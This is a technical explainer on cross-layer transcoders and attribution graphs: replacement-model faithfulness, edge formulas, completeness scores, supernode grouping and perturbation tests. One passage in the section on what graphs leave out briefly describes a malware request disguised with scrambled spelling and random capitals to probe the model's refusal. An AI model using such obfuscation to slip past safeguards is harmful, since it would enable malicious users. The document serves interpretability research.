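The Boolean network has 16 inputs and a known circuit, so a transcoder for it can be checked completely. A language model has too many possible inputs to test and no known circuit, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer research model indirectly, by using it to build two replacement models. The full replacement model runs on any text, but its answer often differs from the original model's. The local replacement model works for a single prompt and always matches the original model's answer, but only because they construct it to match.

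### The full replacement model

The full replacement model runs the network from start to finish with the transcoder's prediction in place of each MLP layer's output. (The first of the 18 layers has no MLP, so there are 17 to replace.) Attention works as usual. During training, the transcoder always read the original network's residual stream, but in the replacement model it reads a stream that already contains its own errors from earlier layers. It never saw such inputs in training, and its errors compound.

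The largest transcoder for this model has 10 million features across all layers and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. Its L0 is 88, or about five active features per layer on each token. Its reconstruction error averages about 11.5% of the size of the MLP outputs.

With this transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts came from the non-book portion of the Pile, a public text collection. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removed tokens too easy to be interesting. Agreement would presumably be higher on unfiltered text.

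The figure measures how often the two models produce the same word, so it doesn't show that the transcoder captures half of the mechanism. If the original model gives one word a probability of 40% and another 35%, a small error can reverse their order even if the replacement model works in much the same way. The two models can also produce the same word through different mechanisms. Still, the full replacement model could have failed this test on every prompt, so its successes are some evidence that the transcoder has learned what the MLP layers do. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher than for per-layer transcoders with the same total number.

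### Three changes that make the match exact

A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original network half the time is of little use for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, starting from a run of the original network on that prompt.

They first freeze the attention patterns. They record how much each attention head reads from each earlier token and hold these amounts constant.

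They also freeze the normalisation denominators. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the network divides the stream by a measure of its size. For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and the measure is its length, 5, the layer reads (0.6, 0.8). If the stream doubles to (6, 8), its length doubles too and the layer still reads (0.6, 0.8). With the denominator frozen at 5, the layer would read (1.2, 1.6).

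Finally, for every MLP layer and every token, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the layer's real output and add the difference back as a constant. This constant is an error node in the attribution graph.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, make the same three changes to FLUX.1, an image-generation model, and note that none of them alters the output on the given input. Errors now can't compound, because each layer receives exactly the input it received in the original run. Each feature has the activation its encoder computes from the original model's residual stream, and the final prediction is the same. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds.

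### What an edge measures

Freezing everything else makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*, the edge is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s*→*t*)

*w*(*s*→*t*) = Σ *d*ₛ(ℓ)ᵀ *J*(ℓ→*t*) *e*ₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the source's activation, *d*ₛ(ℓ) is the decoder vector with which it writes to layer ℓ, and *e*ₜ is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix *J* describes how a vector travels from the source to the target, summed over all routes. At each step of a route, the vector either stays at its token in the residual stream or moves to another token through an attention head. *J* excludes routes through MLP layers because the features have replaced those layers.

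Suppose a feature at the word "Dallas" has an activation of 4. At a later word, an attention head places half of its attention on "Dallas". The head's weights turn the feature's decoder vector into one whose dot product with a later feature's encoder vector is 0.6. If this is the only path between the two features and we ignore normalisation, the edge is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. The later feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges plus constant offsets, and the feature becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold.

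Older methods for finding feature circuits either switched off one feature at a time and reran the model, or used gradients to estimate each feature's effect. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that once the nonlinear parts are frozen, a single backward pass from a target gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. Their software does this for open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

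"Exact" applies to the local replacement model, where the edge of 1.2 is a causal effect. Switching off the first feature in that model while holding the others constant lowers the second one's input by 1.2. The original network has neither feature. If its MLP layers had written 4 units less along the first feature's decoder direction, and attention had stayed the same, the residual stream would have had 1.2 units less along the second feature's encoder direction. The edge doesn't establish that the pattern detected by the first feature's encoder caused the MLP layers to write along the first direction, or that any later MLP layer responds to the second.

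### Why an exact match isn't evidence of a shared mechanism

Suppose one number in an MLP layer's output is 5 on some prompt and the transcoder predicts 3. The local replacement model adds the error of 2 back to the prediction and gives 5. Now suppose the layer's input changes slightly, so that the real output rises to 7 but the transcoder's prediction rises only to 3.5. The error stays fixed at 2, so the local model gives 5.5. It matched the original exactly before the change, but it reproduces only a quarter of the increase.

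Any dictionary passes the first check. If we fill a transcoder with random numbers and it predicts −40, the error is 45 and the local model still gives 5. If the transcoder always outputs zero, the error is 5 and the local model still matches the original, even though it now represents the layer as not responding to its input. The match is exact because the error term adds back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so it can't distinguish a good transcoder from a useless one.

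Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. The comparison is a little generous, because even a tangent line, the simplest useful Taylor approximation, has the correct slope at the point as well as the correct value. Adding the errors back to the local model guarantees only the value. In the example, the correct slope would give a rise of 2, but the local model gives 0.5. Olah tried a Jacobian penalty on the absolute-value network to correct the slope during training.

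The errors are still worth adding because, without them, an early mistake would change the input to every later feature, and the graph would describe a computation that never took place in the original network. Other tests are needed to show whether the replacement model uses the same mechanism as the original.

### Effects that could have failed to appear

Suppressing an edge's source in the original network almost always changes its target as predicted, however bad the transcoder is. For the edge of 1.2, the researcher subtracts the first feature's contribution from the original network's MLP outputs, holds attention fixed, and multiplies the resulting residual stream by the second feature's encoder vector. The same multiplication produced the edge, so the input to the second feature falls by 1.2, and would do so even if both features were random vectors.

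Knock-on effects test whether a graph describes the original model. Suppose the graph has the path A → B → C → "Austin". Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically. But B is only a measurement on the original's residual stream, and the original has no such feature to pass the change on to C. C falls as predicted only if the original's MLP layers respond to the change in the stream as the transcoder's features do.

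Ameisen and colleagues tried this on the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, which the model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph has two paths to that answer, one through "sport" features and one from his name. Suppressing the features at the start of either path affected the prediction a lot but affected the other path's features less. If the two paths had been a single process in the original model, suppressing one would probably have disrupted the other.

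They also ran broader tests on a sample of 20 prompts. In one, they suppressed every feature in each graph, one at a time, over three layers beginning with the layer it reads from. They recorded how much each later feature changed as a share of its original activation. They then compared these changes with the influence of one feature on another in the graph, which takes into account all the paths between them. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. (This measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation.)

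This is good evidence that strong connections in the graph tend to matter in the original model. But some of the agreement is built in, because many of the pairs have a direct edge between them. The test also ignores the sign of each effect, so it wouldn't detect a feature that promotes another in the graph but suppresses it in the original model. The first objection applies less to a related test on the final prediction. In that test, a feature's influence along all paths predicted the effect of suppressing it better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The longer paths therefore contain information about the original model that the direct edges don't.

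### Disturbing both models in the same way

A more demanding experiment compared the two models as wholes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token inside the original network and the local replacement model, holding attention fixed in both. At each later layer, they measured each model's response by subtracting its unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones.

The researchers used three kinds of change: adding a random direction to the residual stream, adding a feature's encoder vector, or altering a feature in an earlier layer. They consider altering an earlier feature the most realistic, because a random direction may fall where the model has little activity, and an encoder vector is by definition a direction to which the replacement model is especially sensitive.

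One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the responses had the same length, that angle alone would produce an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so at this distance they seem to differ mostly in direction. The average cosine ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the kind of change and the layer.

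After that, the errors compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the response got worse gradually, while its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators are the cause. In the original network, a disturbance that makes the stream larger also makes the network divide by a larger number, which limits the effect, but the local model keeps dividing by the old number.

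Larger dictionaries did no better on this test, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately and matched the original model's next token more often. For the largest dictionaries, the directions were slightly less accurate and the sizes were worse. Choosing a transcoder by its outputs alone would therefore have favored one that was no more faithful to the mechanism, and perhaps slightly less. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error than the cross-layer transcoder one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the errors then grew slightly faster.

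These results seem at odds with the many case studies in which suppressing features had the expected effect. Part of the reason is that the case studies use a less demanding test. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppress a whole group of features and check only whether other groups and the output move in the right direction. They try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Setting the features to zero often doesn't change the prediction much, so they set them to the negative of their normal values or beyond, a larger change than the features would ordinarily undergo.

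Over a few layers, the local replacement model is a reasonable guide to the direction in which the original model will respond. This supports reading a short stretch of a graph as an approximate abstraction of the original. It gives much weaker support for reading the stretch as a list of the original's parts, because such a list would have to predict what each feature does at each layer. Over many layers, the local model behaves increasingly like a separate model, so a claim about a long path needs to be tested with its own intervention.

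### Completeness and replacement scores

Nobody can run perturbation tests on every graph, so researchers also score graphs by how much of them consists of error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. If *N* is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other is

*B* = *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + …

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights.

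From *B*, researchers calculate the **replacement score**, the share of influence on the output that starts at tokens rather than error nodes. For the **completeness score**, they find the share of each node's incoming edges that doesn't come from error nodes, then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

In a simple example graph, the output gets 0.9 of its input from a feature and 0.1 from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.5 × 0.9, so the replacement score is 0.45. The completeness score is a weighted average of the non-error shares of the output and the feature. The output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.9, and the feature has a weight of 0.9 and a share of 0.5, so the score is 1.35 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.71. Completeness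 is higher because it includes the last step of a path even if the first step is unexplained, while the replacement score includes only paths that researchers can trace all the way back to a token.

Unlike the exact match, these scores would identify a random dictionary, because its graph would be almost all errors. However, they can't detect a transcoder that predicts the right outputs using different steps from the network's. The cross-layer transcoder for the Boolean network had no reconstruction error, so its graphs would get a 1 on both scores despite leaving out one of the network's two steps.

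### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two stages. First they keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. Then they keep the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep graphs readable. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. It also lowers completeness by about 20%, because anything removed counts as an error.

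They illustrate the cost with a prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Published diagrams are smaller still, because researchers choose which of the remaining nodes to draw. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often omit uninteresting parts that the model needs, such as features for "this is a maths problem". A published diagram might therefore be a correct partial account, but the score of the graph behind it doesn't apply to it.

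### What the graphs leave out

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. It represents something the original network computed and the transcoder missed, so a path traced back to one stops there. In the worst case Ameisen and colleagues describe, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and random capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The features involved in the refusal were visible, but nobody could trace what had triggered them. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on unusual text like this.

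Graphs also omit inactive features, though a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature stayed off. For example, a familiar name may suppress features that lead a model to say it can't answer, and the graph for that name won't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one of the two. Mazur and colleagues point out that the edges into a feature explain its total input even when that total is too low to activate it. Researchers can therefore trace why a feature is off, but they first have to work out which of the millions of inactive features to examine.

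The largest omission is attention. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". Researchers understand fairly well how small transformers do this. An attention head called an induction head finds the token that followed an earlier "Aunt" and copies it. When Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, it had edges directly from "Sally" to features for saying "Sally". Those edges are correct, but the graph omits the search for the earlier "Aunt", which is the central step of the mechanism.

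A multiple-choice question gave a worse result because the graph left a gap that nobody could fill from earlier knowledge. The question asked when the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because of a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Looking further, the researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these play a crucial role, but they could only guess at the rest.

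Perturbation tests that hold attention fixed can't reveal this problem, because two models that respond identically in those tests might still respond differently when a perturbation also changes the attention patterns.

In principle, the same approach extends to attention. How strongly one token attends to another depends on a product of two vectors, one computed from each token's residual stream. If researchers write each stream as a sum of features, the product becomes a sum over pairs of features. In the Sally example, they would hope to find a large contribution from the pair "this token is Aunt" and "the token before this was Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues suggested this approach and warned that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Later that year, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced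 a method that explains attention patterns by such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. Hanna and colleagues describe the method as using sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream.

Another difficulty is attention superposition, in which a model spreads one pattern of attention over several heads, so that no single head shows it clearly. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, discusses early attempts to deal with this. Explaining attention by pairs of features would fill a serious gap in the graphs, but the features would still come from a trained dictionary. Again, only interventions can establish whether the original network's attention heads respond to them.

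### How well replacement models for open networks match the originals

Several papers from 2026 report much higher figures than 50% for models that anyone can download. They measure different things.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied how Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters store and retrieve facts about a user. They used per-layer transcoders with about 164,000 features per layer, and tested each replacement model on 50 prompts for each of three tasks. Depending on the model, the replacement's top token matched the original's on 97.3% to 98.7% of the 150 prompts, which is two to four mismatches per model.

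The prompts were much easier than those for the 18-layer model. Each ended partway through a structured reply, where the model had to fill in a value. In one task, the value was one of four commands, which were to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and removed the prompts on which the model was most confident.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the test included error terms. Its circuits come from local replacement models, which do include them. With error terms and frozen attention, agreement should be perfect except for rounding, so a result just below 100% could come from an excellent full replacement model or from a local one with some rounding error. The two models' probabilities were also almost identical, which fits either explanation.

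In the smallest Qwen model, Mao and colleagues found that suppressing the features they had identified for extracting or retrieving facts had no detectable effect. They argue that a poor transcoder can't be the reason, because the replacement model agrees with the original on 98.7% of the prompts. If the replacement model included the error terms, that agreement doesn't test the transcoder at all. Even if it didn't, a transcoder can predict the right token while spreading the relevant computation over features that the search didn't select. The model may well lack a distinct circuit for these tasks, but matching outputs don't rule out the possibility that the search missed the relevant features.

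In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and tried it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for both models. The scored graphs already include the transcoders' errors, so these scores don't measure how often a full replacement model would agree with the original. The transcoders left about 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, more than the 11.5% error of the 18-layer model's transcoder. Yet their replacement scores are higher than the 0.61 that Ameisen and colleagues give for one prompt. The prompts probably explain some of the difference. One of the GPT-2 examples, which scored 0.77, asks for the opposite of "large".

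Draye and colleagues also tried training a transcoder to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable, so they kept minimising reconstruction error. Given how the Boolean network's transcoder would score, successfully maximising the replacement score might also have encouraged shortcuts.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports that cross-layer transcoders explain about 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs of image models when layers are compared one at a time, with correct inputs. The paper also tests replacing several layers in a row, so that each transcoder layer receives the errors of those before it, as in the full version of the 18-layer model.

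| Original network | What the researchers compared | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Top token of the full replacement model | Varied text, correct predictions with under 80% confidence | 50% agreement |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (Mao and colleagues) | Top token of the replacement model | One position in a structured reply; errors not specified | 97.3–98.7% agreement |
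| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B (Draye and colleagues) | Share of influence traced to tokens | Attribution graphs with errors included | About 0.8 |
| CLIP image models (*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*) | Variance explained in MLP outputs | One layer at a time, correct inputs | About 85–95% |

None of the figures in this table comes from making the same change inside the original model and its replacement and comparing their responses. A replacement model for Qwen-3 might match the original's next token almost every time, but we can't tell from the 97% whether it would do much better on that test than the 18-layer model's transcoder or no better.

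## Supernodes in the acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt about an invented organisation to show how they group features into supernodes. The model is unlikely to have memorised an invented organisation's acronym. They gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG".

In the diagram, the boxes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have an arrow to a box for saying that word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" or "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. These boxes lead to "say DA\_", "say DAG" and finally the output. Each word's box also has an arrow straight to the output, for effects that attention carries there without going through another MLP layer. "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph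 doesn't show.

### Why three features share a box

Three features in the graph are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, so someone studying the transcoder on general text would have reason to keep them separate. On this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one supernode.

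The criterion for grouping features into a supernode depends on the claim being made about the mechanism. Sometimes the features activate in similar contexts, sometimes they have similar links to input or output tokens, and sometimes they have similar edges in the graph. In general, the members of a supernode should promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction.

They also tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their decoder vectors or their edges, but found that no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. This may be because different boxes rely on different kinds of similarity, while a clustering algorithm that uses one measure throughout can't change it for each box. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one box contains features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, along with a feature that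 activates more strongly on "synergy" than on Jordan's name. These features belong together only because of what they contribute on that prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction". They didn't measure how coherent their groups are and leave readers to judge.

### Edges between boxes

Once the features are in boxes, the many edges between two boxes have to become a single arrow. For a source box *S* and a target box *T*, Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average:

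*E*(*S*→*T*) = [Σₜ *f*ₜ · Σₛ *A*′(*s*→*t*)] ÷ Σₜ *f*ₜ

In the sums, *t* ranges over the features in the target box and *s* over those in the source box. *A*′(*s*→*t*) is the edge from *s* to *t* as a share of all input to *t*. The external fraction *f*ₜ is the share of *t*'s input that comes from outside the target box.

Suppose the target box has two features. The first gets all its input from outside the box, including 0.6 from the source box. The second gets half of its input from the first and 0.2 from the source box. Their external fractions are 1.0 and 0.5, so the edge is

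(1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.47

A simple average would be 0.4. The weighting counts the feature that brings a signal into the box more than the one that partly repeats its neighbour's signal. A feature driven entirely by other features in its box would have no weight.

The average doesn't show how the source box's influence is distributed across the target box. If the first feature received 0.7 from the source box and the second received nothing, the edge would still be 0.47. A reader would see an arrow into the whole box, although the source directly affects only one of its members. The formula also sums the effects of the source features, so if one promotes a target and another suppresses it equally, the arrow disappears. This is a good reason to group only features whose effects have the same sign. Edges between features in the same box disappear too, even if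 they represent a step in the computation.

### When a box is a variable

A box is a variable in a causal abstraction only if later steps don't depend on how the activity is divided among its members, as with the two neurons whose sum determined the output. The "Digital" box would meet this condition if every later node responded to the same weighted sum of its three features.

A single value can't always summarize features whose effects have the same sign. Suppose that one unit of activation in the three features raises "say D_" by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and raises another later node by 1, 2 and 3. All the effects are positive, so the features meet the criterion for grouping. But moving one unit of activation from the first feature to the third lowers "say D_" by 2 and raises the other node by 2. No single value for the supernode can predict both results.

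The box could still work in a more limited way if its members always varied together. If the three activations were equal on every prompt, one would be enough to predict both later nodes. The abstraction would then cover any change that raised or lowered all three equally. It would fail if someone suppressed one feature alone, because the box has no value for that state. The "Digital" features probably don't vary together that closely, since they respond to different cases and contexts.

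One could test this directly by suppressing one "Digital" feature in the original network and raising another just enough to bring "say D_" back to its normal level. If the supernode is a variable, everything else downstream should return to normal too. This result would have to hold for each pair of its features and on more than one prompt.

### Steering a whole group

In the main experiments on the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues simultaneously set every feature in a box to the negative of its normal activation. They then measured the total activation of every other box as a fraction of its normal value.

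Suppressing the supernode for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, which was almost guaranteed because a direct edge connects them. The indirect effect on the "say DA_" features is more informative. These features changed when the researchers suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

These results support the arrows between supernodes but not the choice of features within each one. Suppressing all three "Digital" features together would give the same result whether one feature produced the whole effect or each contributed a third.

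The size of the change is another difficulty. The researchers gave the features in a box negative activations, which no prompt could produce in a transcoder. Even then, "say _A" barely affected the answer until they multiplied its activation by −5. They point out that "say _A" contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" acts on the output indirectly, through "say DA_". That explanation is plausible, but it means that two boxes with parallel labels can behave quite differently under the same experiment.

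The choice of layers matters too. The "Analytics" features act mainly through boxes in layer 13 and later, so holding the MLP outputs fixed through those layers would block the knock-on effects. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and then shrink, and steered each "Analytics" feature separately to check. But this didn't test whether one feature could take another's place, only how much each affected the final answer. In the main experiments, picking the range of layers with the largest effect for each box gave a badly chosen group several chances to look important.

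Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as "very coarse" for these reasons. It leaves open whether each group acts as a single variable.

### A new box for every prompt

If a supernode represented a stable unit, it should have the same members wherever the model uses that unit. Ameisen and colleagues checked this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say during" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found none. The number of prompts a feature was active on also depended on the size of the transcoder. In the smallest, with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

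A "say during" box would therefore have different members on different prompts, and someone would have to assemble it again for each one. This makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism seen on one prompt also operates on another.

The right grouping of features can depend on the prompt. On the acronym prompt, it doesn't matter that one "Digital" feature responds more strongly to capital letters and another doesn't. If the prompt asked the model to copy the name exactly as written, that difference might matter, and the same features would then need separate supernodes.

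A supernode can be an abstraction even if its member features change between prompts. We could define one variable for all prompts as the total push towards "during" from every feature that promotes it, with inactive features contributing zero. If the later layers respond only to this total, the variable is legitimate even when two prompts activate entirely different features. But a researcher would have to show across many prompts that the later layers respond this way. The variable is also less interesting closer to the output, where the total push towards "during" is almost the same as the model's prediction.

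### One component or a convenient summary

Haiku may have one component for saying "during", which the transcoder splits into narrower features and the supernode puts back together. Ameisen and colleagues lean towards this reading when they describe individual features as partial contributors to a component of the mechanism. Transcoders with larger dictionaries also divided "during" more finely, which fits this reading.

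The supernode may instead be the analyst's summary of features that do related but different things. The "Michael Jordan" box seems to be a summary of this kind, because its membership depends on the prompt, and a component's membership shouldn't. It includes features for other celebrities, which help explain why the model says "basketball", but those features would belong in a different box if the prompt compared Jordan with one of those celebrities.

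The "Digital" box fits both descriptions in part. Its three features for one word could easily be a single detector that the transcoder has split. But the detector matters here because the word starts with D, and the features have that role only in an explanation of this acronym.

The "during" result counts somewhat against recovery. A small dictionary should be the most likely to use one broad feature for a common component, yet even there no feature covered more than half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues' work on addition is another reason for caution. They could describe every feature's activity exactly there, and they found so many specialised roles that they suspect their broader labels for ordinary language, such as "harmful request", combine features that do different jobs at different depths.

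They suggest that the long-term solution is a hierarchical dictionary, which would learn broad and narrow features together, and mention "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders as one attempt. Such a dictionary would reduce the need to group features by hand, but its broad features would still need the same tests.

### Grouping by probe prompts

Grouping features by hand can take a researcher one or two hours per graph, and several projects have tried to automate it. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features using a fixed set of rules. They worked with a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 2.5 million features.

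For each graph, a language model writes four or five short "probe" prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. For the Dallas question, one was "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Birardi and Paulo record where each feature is most active in each probe. On the original prompt, one feature looked like a detector for the word "is". On the probes, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

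The rules sort features into four roles. A feature may respond to one word or to a family of related words, promote an upcoming word, or be active diffusely across the prompt. Birardi and Paulo interpret the diffuse features as representing relations. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the rules' thresholds by hand on a few graphs and didn't measure how much the results depend on the thresholds. They describe the four roles as a deliberate simplification of a finer structure in the data.

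They test the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppress the boxes for Indiana and its capital, amplify those for Minnesota and its capital, and check whether the model now names Saint Paul. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention change as a result.

They compare the result with a matched random control, which uses the same number of features from the same layers, all taken from outside the boxes related to the task. A second control uses the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, and matches the total influence of the labelled boxes. The table shows how often each method produced the intended answer.

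| Task | Swaps | Labelled boxes | Matched random | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly pick out something that neither the number of features nor their influence explains. The success rates are somewhat inflated, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of boxes for each swap and searched for a steering strength that worked. But they also searched over strengths for the controls, which still did much worse.

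They could compare their groups with human-made ones only for the Dallas graph. In 49 attempts to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times, the human groups 38 times and the random groups never. Nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs, so the human groups supplied only the features to amplify. The automatic method put 458 features into eight groups, while the human annotator had put 21 into five.

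A successful swap doesn't show that the boxes match the steps of the computation. The amplified features can include ones that directly promote the word "Austin", and the model might then give that answer without using anything about Texas. The random control can't rule this out, because it excludes all features related to the task. Birardi and Paulo don't claim that their method identifies the variables inside the model.

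They also report that in three of the four tasks, the matched random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, though they didn't steer the model towards any particular alternative. Suppressing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a box has the right members. In the acronym graph, changes in specific other boxes are more informative than the drop in "DAG".

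### Grouping by description or by effect

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They have a language model describe each feature from text that activates it, then group the features into supernodes based on those descriptions. They tell it to decide how finely to group based on the prompt being analyzed. For the Dallas question, several Southern states might share a supernode while Texas has its own. The method therefore treats supernodes as summaries.

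They compared their boxes with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model was given a description of a box and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the box. It picked correctly 66.6% of the time for the human boxes, 80.8% for automatic boxes made from the 50 most influential features, and 22.1% for random groups. The test measures whether the members of a box share a theme, which favours a method that groups features by their descriptions. A person might group features with different descriptions because those features do the same thing on the prompt.

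Patel and colleagues also tested their method on 100 questions with an intermediate step, such as the state in the Dallas question. It found a box for that step in 97. Setting the whole box to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling the box's activation made the right answer more likely. These changes are much smaller than multiplying by −5 or 20, so they are better evidence about what the box does in normal operation. But they still move all the members together, and the method ignores the edges in the graph, so it cannot check whether the members have matching effects.

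*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by their effects, which brings it closer to what causal abstraction requires. The units are neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, not transcoder features, so each group consists of components of the original network.

The method gives each neuron an input profile, which estimates how much each prompt token contributed to its activation, and an output profile, which estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely next token. To compare two neurons, it measures the similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Neurons therefore need similar inputs and similar outputs to be grouped together. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, the harmonic mean is only 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. The method averages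 these scores over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, so nobody has to regroup the neurons for each prompt.

On questions about state capitals, this produced 16 groups in which only 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on every candidate answer, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. However, Arora and colleagues measure effects only on the final prediction, so two neurons with matching effects could still affect intermediate steps differently. The effects are also estimates from a version of the network with its nonlinear steps frozen.

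The neurons also didn't fall into clearly separate groups. Arora and colleagues report a silhouette score of 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The score is near 1 when the members of each group are much closer to one another than to the nearest other group, and near 0 when the groups overlap. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups. Even when neurons are grouped by what they do, the boundaries between groups seem to depend partly on the researchers' choices.

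## Greater-than and addition: checks against independent analyses

Interventions chosen from a graph can miss a step that the graph leaves out. For a few behaviours, researchers can also check the graph against a mechanism that others worked out without using a replacement model. These behaviours include GPT-2 small picking a later year and language models adding two-digit numbers.

### The circuit for later years

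Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced this behavior to particular attention heads and MLP layers. They scored the model by adding the probabilities of all the years after the start year and subtracting those of the rest. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

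To find the components responsible, they used path patching, which resembles an interchange intervention but changes only what one component sends along one route. The replacement values came from a copy of each sentence in which the war starts in 1701. A component that normally favours years after 1732 will then favour years after 1701, many of which are too early. The route matters if patching it lowers the score.

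The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers (layers 8 to 11, counting from 0). The heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence. Layers 9 to 11 raise the probability of later years, and layer 8 affects the output mostly through those three layers. When everything outside the circuit received the 1701 sentence, the model still scored 72.7%. When the circuit received the 1701 sentence and everything else received the real one, the score fell to −36.6%, which means the model favoured years that were too early.

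Only a few of layer 10's 3,072 neurons matter for this task, and none of them computes "greater than" alone. Each neuron adjusts the scores of the possible years in a fixed pattern, and the start year changes only the size of the adjustment. But the effects of the ten most important neurons add up to a rough version of the right answer.

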